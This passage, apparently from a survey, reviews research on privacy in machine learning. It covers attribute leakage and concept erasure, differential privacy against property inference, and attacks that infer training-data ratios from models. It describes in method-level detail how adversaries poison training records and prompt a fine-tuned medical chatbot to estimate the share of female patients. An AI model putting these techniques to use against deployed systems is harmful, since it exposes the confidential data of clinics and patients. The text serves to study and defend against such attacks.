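The theorem guarantees only that some attribute leaks, so the experiments tested whether ordinary attributes leak as much. Stadler and colleagues chose 12 attributes from LFWA+, such as "smiling", "oval face" and "heavy makeup", deliberately picking subjective ones so that the condition about uncertain labels would plausibly hold. They trained a model for each attribute with the network Melis and colleagues had used for faces. One adversary knew only the label. Another also had the output of the last inner layer, and used a random forest of 50 trees trained on a fifth of the 13,143 photos.

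For each of the 12 tasks, the leakage of at least one other attribute exceeded the model's usefulness. The model for smiles leaked whether the person was white, and the model for oval faces leaked gender. Models barely beat guessing on some tasks, such as judging whether a face is oval, so their usefulness is near zero and almost any leak exceeds it. The results are therefore more informative for tasks that models do well, such as recognising smiles.

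Stadler and colleagues then used gradient reversal, as Liu and colleagues later did, to censor the attribute that had leaked most from each model. That attribute leaked less afterward, but for every task the leakage of another attribute still exceeded the model's usefulness, and sometimes it had grown. They call this a "whack-a-mole" effect.

The same pattern appeared in lower layers, in a larger network and in 5.2 million hospital discharge records from Texas. When the 2018 attack was repeated on the gradient of a single batch, the adversary learned less than it had from the representations, but for every task the leakage of at least one attribute again exceeded the model's usefulness.

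These experiments go beyond Song and Shmatikov's, which tested one sensitive attribute per dataset and so could not show whether censoring it exposed another. Song and Shmatikov also did not separate what the model leaks about the attribute from what the label already reveals about it.

### Erasing one named attribute

A hospital might accept hiding only one attribute, such as race, while others leak. The theorem does not rule this out, and research on it has continued under the name concept erasure, mostly with language models. Some methods provably hide an attribute from linear classifiers, which only add up weighted numbers. More flexible adversaries can still recover the attribute, and *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) described protection against them as "largely an open problem".

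*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) compared the best earlier methods for removing gender or race from representations of short biographies and tweets. Nonlinear adversaries still did 8 to 14 points better than guessing at inferring these attributes. The paper's proposed method, Obliviator, changes the representation in many small steps. Each step lowers a measure of statistical dependence that is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent, while trying to preserve what the main task needs. After these steps, adversaries performed close to guessing.

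Erasing gender still reduced accuracy on the main task, but how much depended on the language model. When the task was to predict a person's profession from their biography, accuracy fell only slightly with representations from DeepSeek-LLM-7B, provided Obliviator could use the profession labels. It fell much more with the older and smaller BERT. Akbari and colleagues infer that the trade-off comes partly from how a model mixes its features, not just from real links between gender and profession.

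*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) reduced the loss of accuracy further with an idea close to information-theoretic censoring. An encoder produces an erased version of the representation, and a decoder has to rebuild the original from that version and the person's gender. Since the decoder receives the gender separately, the encoder can drop it, and a penalty on statistical dependence between the erased version and gender makes it do so. On BERT's representations, an adversary's accuracy for gender fell to about 56 per cent, roughly the level of guessing, while accuracy for profession was about 74 per cent. At the same level of erasure, Obliviator's accuracy for profession was 61 per cent with the profession labels and 56 per cent without them.

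Simai and colleagues also prove that the erasure removes all information about gender and keeps everything else, provided that the decoder rebuilds the original perfectly and the erased version is exactly independent of gender. The proof also assumes that the information worth keeping is independent of gender. Profession is not, because some professions employ mostly women and others mostly men, so a method that hides gender completely has to lose some accuracy on profession. In a simulation, small departures from the assumption caused only a little damage.

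A defender repeating the 2019 experiment today would probably do better, at least at removing race from the last layer. The gain is smaller for collaborative learning. Obliviator and the method of Simai and colleagues both need examples labelled with the attribute, and both remove it from representations produced by a finished language model. Neither paper tests the updates that participants exchange during training, when every layer contributes a gradient.

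## Differential privacy against property inference

Censoring removes only attributes chosen in advance, and a low score for one adversary is weak evidence that another will also score low. Differential privacy avoids both problems. It adds random noise during training, which limits what any adversary can learn, whatever their method, computing power or auxiliary data. How much it helps against property inference depends on whose contribution the noise hides.

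### The definition and its unit

Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as a training run with added noise, and let D₁ and D₂ be two "neighbouring" datasets. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set A of possible results,

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ A] + δ

When ε is small, any result is almost as likely from one dataset as from the other. The term δ allows for rare exceptions and is often 0.00001.

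If δ is negligible, a limit on guessing follows. Suppose an adversary considers D₁ and D₂ equally probable and then sees the result. By Bayes' rule the result can shift the odds by a factor of at most e^ε, so the adversary guesses right at most

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

of the time. This is 52.5 per cent at ε = 0.1, 73 per cent at ε = 1 and 99.97 per cent at ε = 8. The same number is also the highest AUC that any attack can reach.

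The unit of protection depends on how "neighbouring" is defined. Under record-level privacy, D₁ and D₂ differ in one record, such as one photo. Under participant-level privacy, they differ in all of one participant's data, such as when one training run uses Bob's album and the other uses a different album in its place.

Record-level and participant-level differential privacy usually rely on the same method. For record-level privacy, the training algorithm clips each record's gradient, shortening it to a maximum length S if it is longer, and adds random noise in proportion to S. For participant-level privacy, it does the same to each participant's whole update.

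### Why hiding each photo does not hide the album

Two albums that differ in k photos are k steps apart, and each step can multiply the odds by e^ε. For a group of k records, the guarantee therefore weakens from ε to kε. If the noise gives each photo an ε of 0.1, an adversary who wants to know whether a group of Bob's photos shows people with glasses faces these limits:

| Photos in the group | ε for the group | Highest possible share of right guesses |
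|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 73% |
| 50 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 200 | 20 | 99.9999998% |

If Alice appears in 200 of Bob's photos, the limit has no practical value, and a δ above zero loosens it further. Record-level privacy does help her if she appears in only one.

A simple example shows that an attack can succeed when the limit is weak, though a weak limit does not guarantee success. Suppose Bob releases only the number of his photos that show glasses. One photo changes this count by at most 1, so adding Laplace noise with an average size of 10 gives an ε of 0.1 per photo. If Bob has 200 photos, the true count is 200 when everybody wears glasses and 0 when nobody does. An adversary who answers "glasses" whenever the noisy count exceeds 100 is wrong about once in 44,000 tries, even though the noisy count reveals almost nothing about any single photo.

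Salem and colleagues use a noisy sum in much the same way to prove that differential privacy does not imply resistance to property inference. They also point to practical cases, including a differentially private classifier of network traffic that still revealed whether its training data included visits to Google's website.

This is how record-level privacy is meant to work. It hides whether any one patient took part in a study, but not what the study found. A property that many of Bob's photos share is like the study's finding, because it doesn't depend much on any single photo.

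Record-level noise can still make an attack harder in practice. *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (2022) tested attacks that infer the property ratio of a trained model's training set, and the attacks became less accurate as ε fell to 1.0 and then 0.12. The paper suggests two explanations that don't depend on the noise hiding the ratio. The models may have learned too little to reveal it, or they may have differed too much from the adversary's imitation models, which were trained without noise. An adversary could remove that difference by training the imitation models with the same noise.

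### What participant-level privacy guarantees

If the unit of privacy is Bob's whole dataset, the number of photos with glasses no longer matters. Replacing an album where every photo shows glasses with one where none do counts as a single change. At a participant-level ε of 1, an adversary who starts with even odds can tell which album Bob has at most 73 per cent of the time. At an ε of 8 the limit is 99.97 per cent, which hardly constrains the adversary.

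Published values of ε are not always comparable, because some definitions compare a training run that includes Bob to one without him. Under those definitions, replacing his album takes two steps, removing it and adding the other, so the limit on guessing uses 2ε. A published ε of 1 then allows an attacker to guess correctly up to 88 per cent of the time.

The guarantee also limits only what Bob's own data reveal. If every other clinic in a region treats many patients with a certain disease, an adversary can infer that the one clinic that added perfect noise does too. The even odds assumed for the adversary must therefore already account for everything the other participants' data show.

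### A gender classifier that did not learn

Melis and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that participant-level privacy would, in theory, limit all their attacks. They tried to train their gender classifier on Labeled Faces in the Wild with an existing participant-level algorithm. The classifier did not converge with any number of participants they tried, up to 30, so they had no working model to attack.

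The size of the noise explains this. The server clips every update to length S, adds them up, adds noise with standard deviation zS to each weight, and divides by the number of participants n. Here z sets the strength of the protection. For a model with d weights, the noise in the average has a length of about

zS√d / n

while the average update is at most S long. The face model has roughly a million weights, so √d is about 1,000. With z = 1 and 30 participants, the noise is some 33 times as long as the longest possible update. With 1,000 participants the two are equally long, and with 10,000 the noise is a tenth as long. Noise partly cancels over many rounds while useful changes accumulate, so training can tolerate a good deal of it, but not 33 times the signal in every round.

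Large groups also let the server pick a small random share of the participants for each round. An adversary then cannot be sure that Bob took part, so the same noise yields a smaller ε. Hospitals that all take part in every round do not get this reduction. Melis and colleagues concluded that participant-level privacy gives reasonable accuracy only with at least thousands of participants.

Better algorithms can reduce this loss of accuracy but not eliminate it. *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error of any private federated estimator. In its experiments, participant-level noise reduced accuracy less when each participant held more data, so it suits hospitals better than phones.

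### Local and central noise against the 2018 attack

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020) tested the 2018 attack, which De Cristofaro helped develop, against differential privacy. It used the same faces and the same network, with gender as the main task and race as the property. Between 5 and 30 participants trained for 300 rounds with equal shares of the data, and only the adversary and the target had photos with the property.

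In the local version, each participant clips the gradients of their own records and adds noise to them, which gives record-level privacy. In the central version, the server clips the participants' updates and adds noise to their sum, which gives participant-level privacy, provided the participants trust the server with their updates. Naseri and colleagues looked for values of ε at which the classifier still worked, then ran the attack. The table shows the gender classifier's accuracy in per cent, followed by the attack's AUC.

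| Participants | No noise | Local, ε = 10.7 | Central, ε = 8.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90 / 0.97 | 83 / 0.95 | 85 / 0.94 |
| 10 | 89 / 0.87 | 81 / 0.86 | 83 / 0.85 |
| 20 | 87 / 0.70 | 78 / 0.70 | 79 / 0.68 |
| 25 | 85 / 0.54 | 70 / 0.52 | 77 / 0.50 |
| 30 | 81 / 0.48 | 68 / 0.47 | 73 / 0.45 |

Neither version stopped the attack. The noise lowered the attack's AUC by at most 0.04 and the classifier's accuracy by 5 to 15 percentage points. Increasing the number of participants from 5 to 30 made the attack no better than guessing, even without noise.

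With more central noise, at an ε of 4.7, the classifier reached only 51 to 59 per cent accuracy, and Naseri and colleagues report no attack results for that setting. Their experiment therefore shows that participant-level privacy did not help at a noise level where the classifier worked, but it does not rule out that stronger noise would have. They say that central noise can in theory defend against the attack, though with a large loss of accuracy.

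These results are consistent with the theory, since an ε of 8.1 allows an AUC of up to 0.9997 and the attack reached 0.94. Ruling out an AUC of 0.94 would require a participant-level ε below about 2.75, but Naseri and colleagues' classifier had already stopped working at 4.7.

The true ε was probably also much higher than 8.1. They report a noise strength of z = 0.7. If all participants took part in all 300 rounds, as in the 2018 set-up they followed, standard accounting gives an ε of roughly 400. Sampling some participants in each round would lower this, but with only five to choose from, it could hardly bring ε near 8. Adding less noise than an ε of 8.1 requires would also explain why their classifier learned when the one in 2018 did not.

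Naseri and colleagues had more success against membership inference. With four participants and small images in 100 classes, an active attack by a participant was right 75 per cent of the time without noise, 55 per cent with local noise (ε = 8.6) and 52 per cent with central noise (ε = 5.8), where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The noise reduced the attack almost to guessing even though the formal limits at these values of ε are as loose as before. This is probably because one record changes an update only slightly, so moderate noise hides it, whereas the traces of a shared property add up over hundreds of photos. Good results against membership inference are therefore not evidence of safety from property inference.

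### Few participants, and very small models

More recent experiments confirm that participant-level noise worsens predictions in small groups. In *Fed-IGTD*, Chushig-Muzo, Milara and colleagues (2026) trained a small image network with five participants over 15 rounds, on tables of medical, financial and sensor data converted into images. As they increased the noise, the F1 score averaged over the classes fell from about 0.95 to 0.27 on radar data and from about 0.74 to 0.40 on sonar data. They attribute the loss mainly to the noise, and much less to clipping or to giving all participants equal weight. For small or sensitive datasets, they recommend a larger group or a less strict ε.

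By the formula zS√d / n, training fewer weights also reduces the noise. Rangwala, Sinnott and Buyya (2025) do this in *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning* to defend against property inference, aiming to hide facts about an organisation, such as how common a diagnosis is at a clinic. Their 96 participants are grouped into regions, and each region's coordinator passes on only the sum of its members' updates. Each participant clips its whole update and adds noise before sending it, so the unit of privacy is a participant even though the noise is local. Where the noise is added therefore does not by itself determine what it protects.

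A network of about 500,000 weights, trained from scratch, did no better than guessing. Rangwala and colleagues then took a public image model, froze it, compressed its representation to 32 numbers and trained only a final layer of 66 weights. At an ε of 0.99, with 16 participants in each of six regions, this layer sorted images into two groups with 83 per cent accuracy, compared with 97 per cent without noise. The same method reached 76 per cent on news articles, compared with 94 per cent without noise.

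With an ε of 0.99, an adversary who starts at even odds can reach at most 73 per cent confidence, which is real protection, but this limit applies only to somebody who sees the regional sums. The coordinator receives each participant's update separately, with only that participant's noise on it. By the same accounting, the coordinator's ε is about 4.6, which raises the limit to 99 per cent. Secure aggregation within the region would remove this weakness.

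Rangwala and colleagues also found that, in their model of clinics with similar patients, the other participants' data already contained about 38 per cent of the information about one participant's mix of classes. No amount of noise on that participant's updates can remove this information. They measured accuracy at a fixed privacy guarantee and did not run an attack, so how well the batch property classifier would do against such a small final layer remains unknown.

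### Guarantees for a property

Participant-level privacy hides everything about Bob's data, which may be far more than he needs. If he only wants to hide how many of his photos show glasses, a narrower guarantee might require less noise. Researchers have proposed several such guarantees.

*Attribute Privacy* (2020) distinguishes two kinds of secret. A hospital may want to hide a property of its own dataset, such as the share of its patients with diabetes, without minding if the share in the general population becomes known. Or it may want to hide the population's share. The paper builds on the Pufferfish framework, in which the data holder declares the secrets to protect and a set of assumptions about what an attacker believes beforehand.

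Chen and Ohrimenko (2022), in *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms*, use a simpler definition. Let θ₁ describe a source of data in which 45 per cent of people have the property, and θ₂ one in which 55 per cent do. The data holder lists all such pairs that an adversary should be unable to tell apart. A procedure M satisfies distribution privacy if, for each listed pair, in either order,

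Pr[M(data) ∈ A | data from θ₁] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(data) ∈ A | data from θ₂] + δ

The formula has the same form as differential privacy, so it places the same limit on guessing the property. The noise only has to hide the change that the property causes in the result. For example, if a larger share of women among a shop's customers shifts average income and average investments in a fixed proportion, it is enough to add noise to the two averages in that same proportion. Natural variation in the data can also count towards the noise.

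Chen and Ohrimenko tested this on the 1994 US census. They released five statistics about groups of 100 people, including average age, weekly hours and the number of women. The adversary tried to tell whether 45 or 55 per cent of the group earned more than 50,000 dollars, and was right 75 per cent of the time without a defence. At an ε of 0.1, the defences reduced its accuracy to close to 50 per cent.

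At an ε of 1, protecting the group of 100 with ordinary differential privacy produced an error of about 1,540 over the five statistics, while the best property-specific method produced an error of about 13. But an ε of 1 lets an attacker guess right up to 73 per cent of the time, hardly less often than the attack did with no defence. At an ε of 0.2, the best method's error was 70, on statistics that mostly lie between 0 and 100. The strong defence, at an ε of 0.1, must therefore have removed most of the statistics' usefulness.

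Applying the idea to a shared model is harder because the data holder has to know how the released result changes with the property. This is feasible for five averages but very difficult for the updates of a million weights over hundreds of rounds. Like censoring, the method protects only the properties on the list. *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (2026) argues that attribute privacy gives no directly usable limit on an adversary's accuracy, because it concerns the process that generates the data rather than a model's outputs. The paper instead measures how much accuracy the adversary loses, and bounds this loss in terms of differences in how the model treats different groups.

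Two recent papers address these obstacles. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) deals with how such guarantees combine over repeated releases, which matters because every training round releases another update. *Sliced Rényi Pufferfish Privacy* (2025) adds noise by direction and extends the approach to training with clipped gradients. One of its tests uses 303 records of heart patients and treats each patient's sex as the secret, so the test is closer to preventing attribute inference than to hiding what a hospital's patients have in common.

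## The share of women in a medical chatbot's training dialogues

A clinic that fine-tunes a chatbot on its own consultations and puts it online shares no training updates with anyone. The adversary has only the finished model, or only a chat interface to it, and tries to infer a fact about the whole training set, such as the share of patients who were women or who came about a mental disorder. This is property inference in the later sense of the term, and the share is called the property ratio. Differential privacy adds noise to protect individual records and is not designed to hide such a ratio.

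### From weights to queries

Attacks that infer ratios predate the attack on Bob's photos. In *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (2015), Ateniese and colleagues introduced the usual method. The adversary trains many imitation models, called shadow models, some on data with the property and others on data without it, and then trains a classifier on their weights. Melis and colleagues treated this attack as inference about a whole class. Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko (2020), in *Dataset-Level Attribute Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, list it among attacks on properties of a dataset, and later papers generally do the same.

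Weights are hard to compare because swapping two units in a layer of a fully connected network, together with all their connections, changes the order of the weights but not the function the network computes. Ten units have about 3.6 million possible orders. Ganju and colleagues (2018) removed much of this variation by sorting the units before training the further classifier. Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar (2021), in *Property Inference from Poisoning*, reran this attack on models that predict from census records whether somebody earns more than 50,000 dollars. With 1,000 shadow models, the adversary correctly identified whether 40 or 60 per cent of 1,000 training records described women 96 per cent of the time.

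An adversary who can only query the model cannot see its weights, so Zhang and colleagues used its outputs instead. Their adversary sends the model a fixed set of up to 1,000 records and joins the probabilities it returns into one list. A simple classifier learns to recognise the ratio from labelled lists produced in the same way by about 100 shadow models.

In one test, two hospitals each contributed 2,000 patient records to a joint model that predicts whether a patient will be kept in hospital. One hospital tried to infer whether women made up a third or two thirds of the other's patients, and was right 73 per cent of the time, or 69 per cent when the records had no gender column. Gender had almost no correlation with length of stay, but it did correlate with 15 of the 139 other columns. Cryptographic secure computation would not have prevented the inference, because it hides everything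 except the finished model, which was all the first hospital used.

A newcomer to such a partnership is especially exposed. Zhang and colleagues let the adversary compare the versions of the joint model from before and after a third party joined. On census records, the adversary correctly inferred the newcomer's majority gender 63 to 87 per cent of the time, depending on the mixture.

### Planting records to sharpen the signal

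Queries alone worked less well in the census test by Chase and colleagues, where the adversary saw only the predicted label. Guesses about the share of women were right 61 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. They addressed this with poisoning, in which the adversary contributes some of the training records, chosen so that the model's answers depend on the share of women.

Suppose there are 900 honest records and 40 per cent of the women in them have high incomes. The adversary adds 100 records of women, all labelled "high income".

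| Women among the honest records | With high income | All women after poisoning | Share labelled "high income" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 (40%) | 144 | 460 | 244/460 = 53% |
| 540 (60%) | 216 | 640 | 316/640 = 49% |

The planted records have more influence when there are fewer genuine ones. Given only that a person is a woman, a classifier will predict the more common label for women, which is "high income" in the first row and "low income" in the second, so a single query reveals the ratio.

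Real records have many columns, and most of the people they describe are far from this tipping point. The adversary finds records near it by training a group of models and keeping the records on which they disagree. The adversary then trains shadow models with the same planted records to learn how to interpret the target model's answers. With 3 per cent of the training data poisoned and only 100 shadow models, the adversary inferred the share of women correctly 99 per cent of the time.

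Poisoning also exposed a property unrelated to the rest of the data. Chase and colleagues added a column of random zeros and ones to the census records and tried to infer how common the ones were. The attack on the weights was right 52 per cent of the time, while the poisoning attack, with 5 per cent of the records planted, was right every time. An irrelevant attribute can therefore leak if any of the data come from strangers.

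The proof behind the attack assumes a classifier that generalises well, so models that generalise better should leak more. The experiments mostly support this. With 1,000 training records, the attack's accuracy fell from 100 per cent for a network with one hidden layer to 81 per cent for one with five, which generalises less well from so little data. Accuracy rose back to 92 per cent with ten times as many training records, although the adversary also used more shadow models in that run.

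The adversary needs many records both with and without the property. Poisoning also makes the model somewhat worse, mainly by making it predict the planted label too often. Chase and colleagues argue that a partner with only query access would hardly notice, but someone who inspects the training data might.

### A chatbot that invents patients

Unlike a classifier, a language model can generate new text resembling its training data when an adversary prompts it. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) tested this on ChatDoctor, a public collection of patients' questions with doctors' replies. They used GPT-4o to label each patient's gender and kept only the dialogues in which it was clear. They then drew sets of 6,500 dialogues in which 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the patients were women, three sets for each ratio, and fine-tuned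 language models on them. They chose Llama-1 and Pythia because both were released before ChatDoctor, so their original training could not have included it, and added the newer Llama-3.

The sampling attack requires nothing but the ability to send prompts. The adversary supplies an opening, such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question.", and lets the chatbot continue. A fine-tuned model tends to carry on as one of the patients in its training data would. The adversary collects many continuations, has another language model label the gender of each invented patient, and calculates the share of women. If 1,000 continuations describe 600 women, 250 men and 150 people of unclear gender, the estimate is

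600 / (600 + 250) = 0.71

Huang and colleagues generated 2,000 continuations for each of three openings and averaged the three estimates. With one of the Llama-3 models, only 500 continuations were enough to bring the error below two percentage points.

Dropping the unclear cases skews the estimate unless they are equally common among women and men. Suppose half of a clinic's patients are women, and nine in ten women but only six in ten men write something that reveals their gender. The attack then counts 45 women for every 30 men and estimates that 60 per cent of patients are women. The experiment avoided this problem because its training dialogues had already passed a filter for clear gender, but a real clinic's dialogues would not be filtered this way.

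The word-frequency attack requires much more of the adversary. They must know which base model the clinic used, how it was fine-tuned and on how many dialogues, and they must have similar dialogues of their own.

1. The adversary fine-tunes shadow models on dialogues with 20, 30, 40 and so on up to 80 per cent women, five or six models for each ratio.
2. Each shadow model generates about 100,000 texts for every opening, and the adversary records how often each word occurs.
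3. An algorithm picks the words whose frequency best follows the ratio, and a set of decision trees learns to predict the ratio from them.
4. The adversary counts the same words in texts from the clinic's chatbot and reads off the estimate.

This method requires at least 35 fine-tuning runs, each taking between an hour and a half and three hours on two graphics processors, while the batch property classifier needed less than a minute.

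### The patient's words, or only the doctor's

Which attack works better depends on what the clinic trained the model to predict. Write x for the patient's message and y for the doctor's reply. In question-answering mode, the model learns only to produce the reply, and training minimises

−log P(y | x)

In chat-completion mode, it learns to produce the entire dialogue, so that it can also help patients write their questions. Training then minimises

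−log P(x) − log P(y | x)

A higher share of female patients makes messages from women more common, which changes P(x). It doesn't change P(y | x), the distribution of replies to a given message, because the message already shows whether the patient is a woman. A model that learned P(y | x) perfectly would therefore contain no trace of the share of women. Any leakage in question-answering mode must come from imperfect learning, for example because fine-tuning on replies also shifts how the model writes patients' messages.

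The results fit this reasoning. The table gives the average error over the three ratios, in percentage points. Always answering "50 per cent" would give errors of 20, 0 and 20 points, an average of about 13.

| Base model | Question-answering: sampling | Question-answering: word frequency | Chat-completion: sampling | Chat-completion: word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 17.8 | 8.5 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
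| Pythia | 26.8 | 13.1 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3 | 14.5 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 3.9 |

In chat-completion mode, the sampling attack came within four percentage points of the true share for every base model and did better than the word-frequency attack, which takes more computation. In question-answering mode, the sampling attack did worse than always answering 50 per cent. The word-frequency attack did slightly better than this baseline with the two Llama models and no better with Pythia.

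The sampling attack failed in question-answering mode because it mostly measured the base model. Before any fine-tuning, 64 per cent of the patients that Llama-1 invented were women. After fine-tuning on replies to patients of whom 30 per cent were women, the estimate was off by 37 points. When 50 per cent were women, it was off by 15 points. Both errors are what one would expect if the model kept inventing about two women for every man. At 70 per cent the error was only 1.5 points, probably because that share happened to be close to the one the model already produced.

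Shadow models can correct for such a habit because they start from the same base model and share the habit. This is also why the adversary has to know the base model. When Huang and colleagues attacked Llama-1 with shadow models built from Llama-3, the error in question-answering mode rose from 7 points to 20 for the datasets with 30 and 70 per cent women, the same error as always answering 50 per cent. In chat-completion mode, using the wrong base model made little difference.

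In chat-completion mode, the words that best indicated the share of women for Llama-1 were "he", "his", "her" and "female". Their frequencies had correlations with that share above 0.93 in absolute value. In question-answering mode, the list included "ovaries" and "spotting", but also "reluctant", and the correlations were below 0.83 in absolute value. For Pythia, the list included "football". Some of these words may have been selected by chance, because there were few shadow models and the vocabulary was large.

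Diagnoses leaked in both modes, since both doctors and patients write about them. For this test, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned on 50,000 dialogues, of which 5.1 per cent concerned mental disorders and 12.7 per cent digestive ones. With Llama-3, the sampling attack's estimates of these shares were off by 0.6 and 1.8 percentage points respectively in chat-completion mode, and by 1.4 and 1.8 points in question-answering mode. Estimates from the model before fine-tuning were off by 3.5 and 4.6 points, so the chatbot's outputs contained some information about its training data. But all the target models were fine-tuned on the same 50,000 dialogues, so the test does not show that the attack could distinguish one clinic's share from another's.

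It also missed most of the dialogues about pregnancy and childbirth, which made up 10.6 per cent of the data. With Llama-3, the estimates were too low by 4.6 percentage points in one mode and 7.7 in the other. Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training made the model avoid such topics. But before fine-tuning, Llama-1 and Pythia, which could not follow instructions when they were released, generated text about childbirth almost as rarely, so safety training may not be the reason.

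When asked directly for the percentage of women, the chatbot gave answers that were about as far off as always guessing 50 per cent, or further. Llama-1 gave the share of digestive disorders to within 0.2 percentage points, but it was 9 points off on childbirth, so the accurate answer was probably luck.

### Training the ratio away

A clinic can remove the leak by discarding dialogues until the ratio of women to men matches a publicly known value, but this wastes data. If 70 per cent of 6,500 dialogues come from women, the clinic would have to drop 2,600 dialogues, or 40 per cent of the total, to have equal numbers from women and men.

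Another option is to change the temperature, a setting that controls how much more often the chatbot picks likely words than unlikely ones. Huang and colleagues tried this with Llama-3 in chat-completion mode. At the normal setting of 1, the sampling attack estimated 36, 52 and 70 per cent for the datasets with 30, 50 and 70 per cent women. At 0.5, the estimates were 20, 45 and 87 per cent. These are less accurate but further apart, so an adversary who knows the temperature and can calibrate with a few shadow models might find the datasets easier to tell apart.

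In *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of a later defence that changes neither the data nor the temperature. The defence uses preference training, which developers usually use to make chatbots polite or cautious, to make the finished model generate dialogues with equal numbers of women and men.

With direct preference optimisation (DPO), the owner first runs the sampling attack on the chatbot. If more than half of the invented patients are women, the owner pairs each text about a man, marked as preferred, with a text about a woman, marked as rejected. Training then raises the probability of the preferred texts relative to the rejected ones, compared with the original model. With group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model generates new texts at every step. Texts about the under-represented gender earn a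 reward of 1 and the others 0, and training stops once the share is within three points of the target. GRPO can correct itself during training because, unlike DPO, it doesn't rely on pairs fixed at the start.

The table shows the results for Llama-1 in chat-completion mode. Errors are on a scale from 0 to 1, and a higher error means better protection.

| Defence | Error of sampling attack | Error of word-frequency attack | Answer quality |
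|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.035 | 0.033 | 0.841 |
| Balanced training data | 0.139 | 0.134 | 0.845 |
| Changed temperature | 0.092 | 0.289 | 0.802 |
| DPO | 0.174 | 0.069 | 0.842 |
| GRPO | 0.136 | 0.082 | 0.841 |
| Always answering 50% | 0.130 | 0.130 | – |

Both kinds of preference training made the sampling attack less accurate than always giving the same answer. The word-frequency attack got worse but still did better than that. The defence changes how many of the invented patients are women, which affects word frequencies only indirectly. On openings that the training had not used, the frequency of "her" still had a correlation above 0.9 with the true ratio. An adversary who knew of the defence could put the shadow models through the same preference training, which would probably improve the attack.

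DPO may protect the training data less than the sampling attack's high error suggests. If half the patients the chatbot invented were women whatever its training data, the attack's error would equal that of the constant answer. An error well above that suggests that DPO overshot, so that models trained mostly on men invent mostly women, and vice versa. The word frequencies on unseen openings also suggest this, since after DPO the word "his" became more common as the share of women in the training data rose. An adversary who suspected this reversal could invert the estimate.

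The answer-quality score did not change, but it was unlikely to detect a change, because it compares the chatbot's replies with those of real doctors and the model scored 0.846 before it had seen any of the dialogues. Huang and colleagues also used a harder test, in which Qwen-2.5-7B learned to do medical calculations. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 17 to 37 per cent. Preference training kept accuracy at 37 per cent, while balancing the data lowered it to 35. The secret in this test was whether 3, 5 or 7 per cent of the problems involved a certain formula for kidney function. Even without a defence, the sampling attack in chat-completion mode had an error of 0.010, compared with 0.013 for a constant answer, so there was little to defend against. Neither experiment combined a strong attack with a test that could detect a loss of quality.

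The defence was also trained on the same openings that the attack used, but a model's owner cannot train it on every prompt an adversary might think of. With four new openings, the sampling attack's error was 0.117 after DPO and 0.076 after GRPO, compared with 0.042 without a defence. The defence was weakest for openings that changed the scene, such as one in which a patient walks into a clinic.

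### Equal error rates as a defence

*Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* proposes a defence for classifiers that comes from fairness research. It addresses a simple adversary who measures the model's accuracy on men and on women. If the model is much more accurate on men, its training data probably came mostly from men. A model that makes the same kinds of mistakes at the same rate for both groups should reveal less about the proportions of men and women in its training data.

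The paper expresses this as a bound. Let Δ be the largest difference between the groups in how often the model answers "yes", comparing only people with the same true label. Let W measure how far the two candidate training populations differ in their mix of groups, from 0 for no difference to 1 when one is all men and the other all women. The share of "yes" answers can then differ between the two populations by at most

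Δ · W

If women make up either 40 or 60 per cent of people at every income level, W is 0.2. With a Δ of 0.1, the gap is at most two percentage points. An adversary with enough queries can measure a two-point gap reliably, so this bound does not limit how often they guess right.

The defence starts from a model trained on one group. The owner then fine-tunes it on data from the other group, mixed with a fifth of the original data to preserve its performance on the first group, and adds a penalty for a large Δ. On 2018 income data for California, the gap in accuracy between men and women fell from 14.3 to 2.5 per cent, and the gap between white and non-white people fell from 15.3 to 3.7 per cent.

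Much of this improvement seems to come from the new data instead of the fairness penalty, since the gap between men and women fell to 4.2 per cent without the penalty. The undefended model was also an extreme case, trained on men alone. Once a tenth of its training data came from women, the gap was at most 1.6 per cent with no defence. An adversary who only compares accuracies could hardly distinguish 40 from 60 per cent women in the first place, and the test did not include the shadow-model attacks that can.

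The method failed when the second group was small. In law student records with five white students for every non-white student, fine-tuning only reduced the gap between the groups from 50 to 25 per cent. The method also requires the owner to know which attribute to protect.

### Whether a ratio harms anybody

A stranger who learns that 70 per cent of a clinic's patients are women has not seen anyone's medical record. Domingo-Ferrer therefore sees little threat to privacy unless a participant's data concern only one or a few people, though he accepts that the disclosure may embarrass the model's owner. To learn a particular patient's diagnosis, an adversary would have to try candidate diagnoses one by one, testing each time whether a record with the patient's details and that diagnosis was in the training data.

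His concern is partly practical. European rules, as he reads them, treat releasing a trained model as nearly as risky as releasing the data, which pushes developers towards defences that can lower accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

The argument is strong for ordinary ratios but weakens as the ratio approaches one. If 5 per cent of a clinic's dialogues concern mental disorders, an adversary who knows that Alice is a patient there learns very little about her from that ratio. If 60 per cent concerned HIV, the adversary would have good reason to suspect that Alice has it. However, a clinic with such a ratio is usually known as a specialist, so the chatbot would reveal little new.

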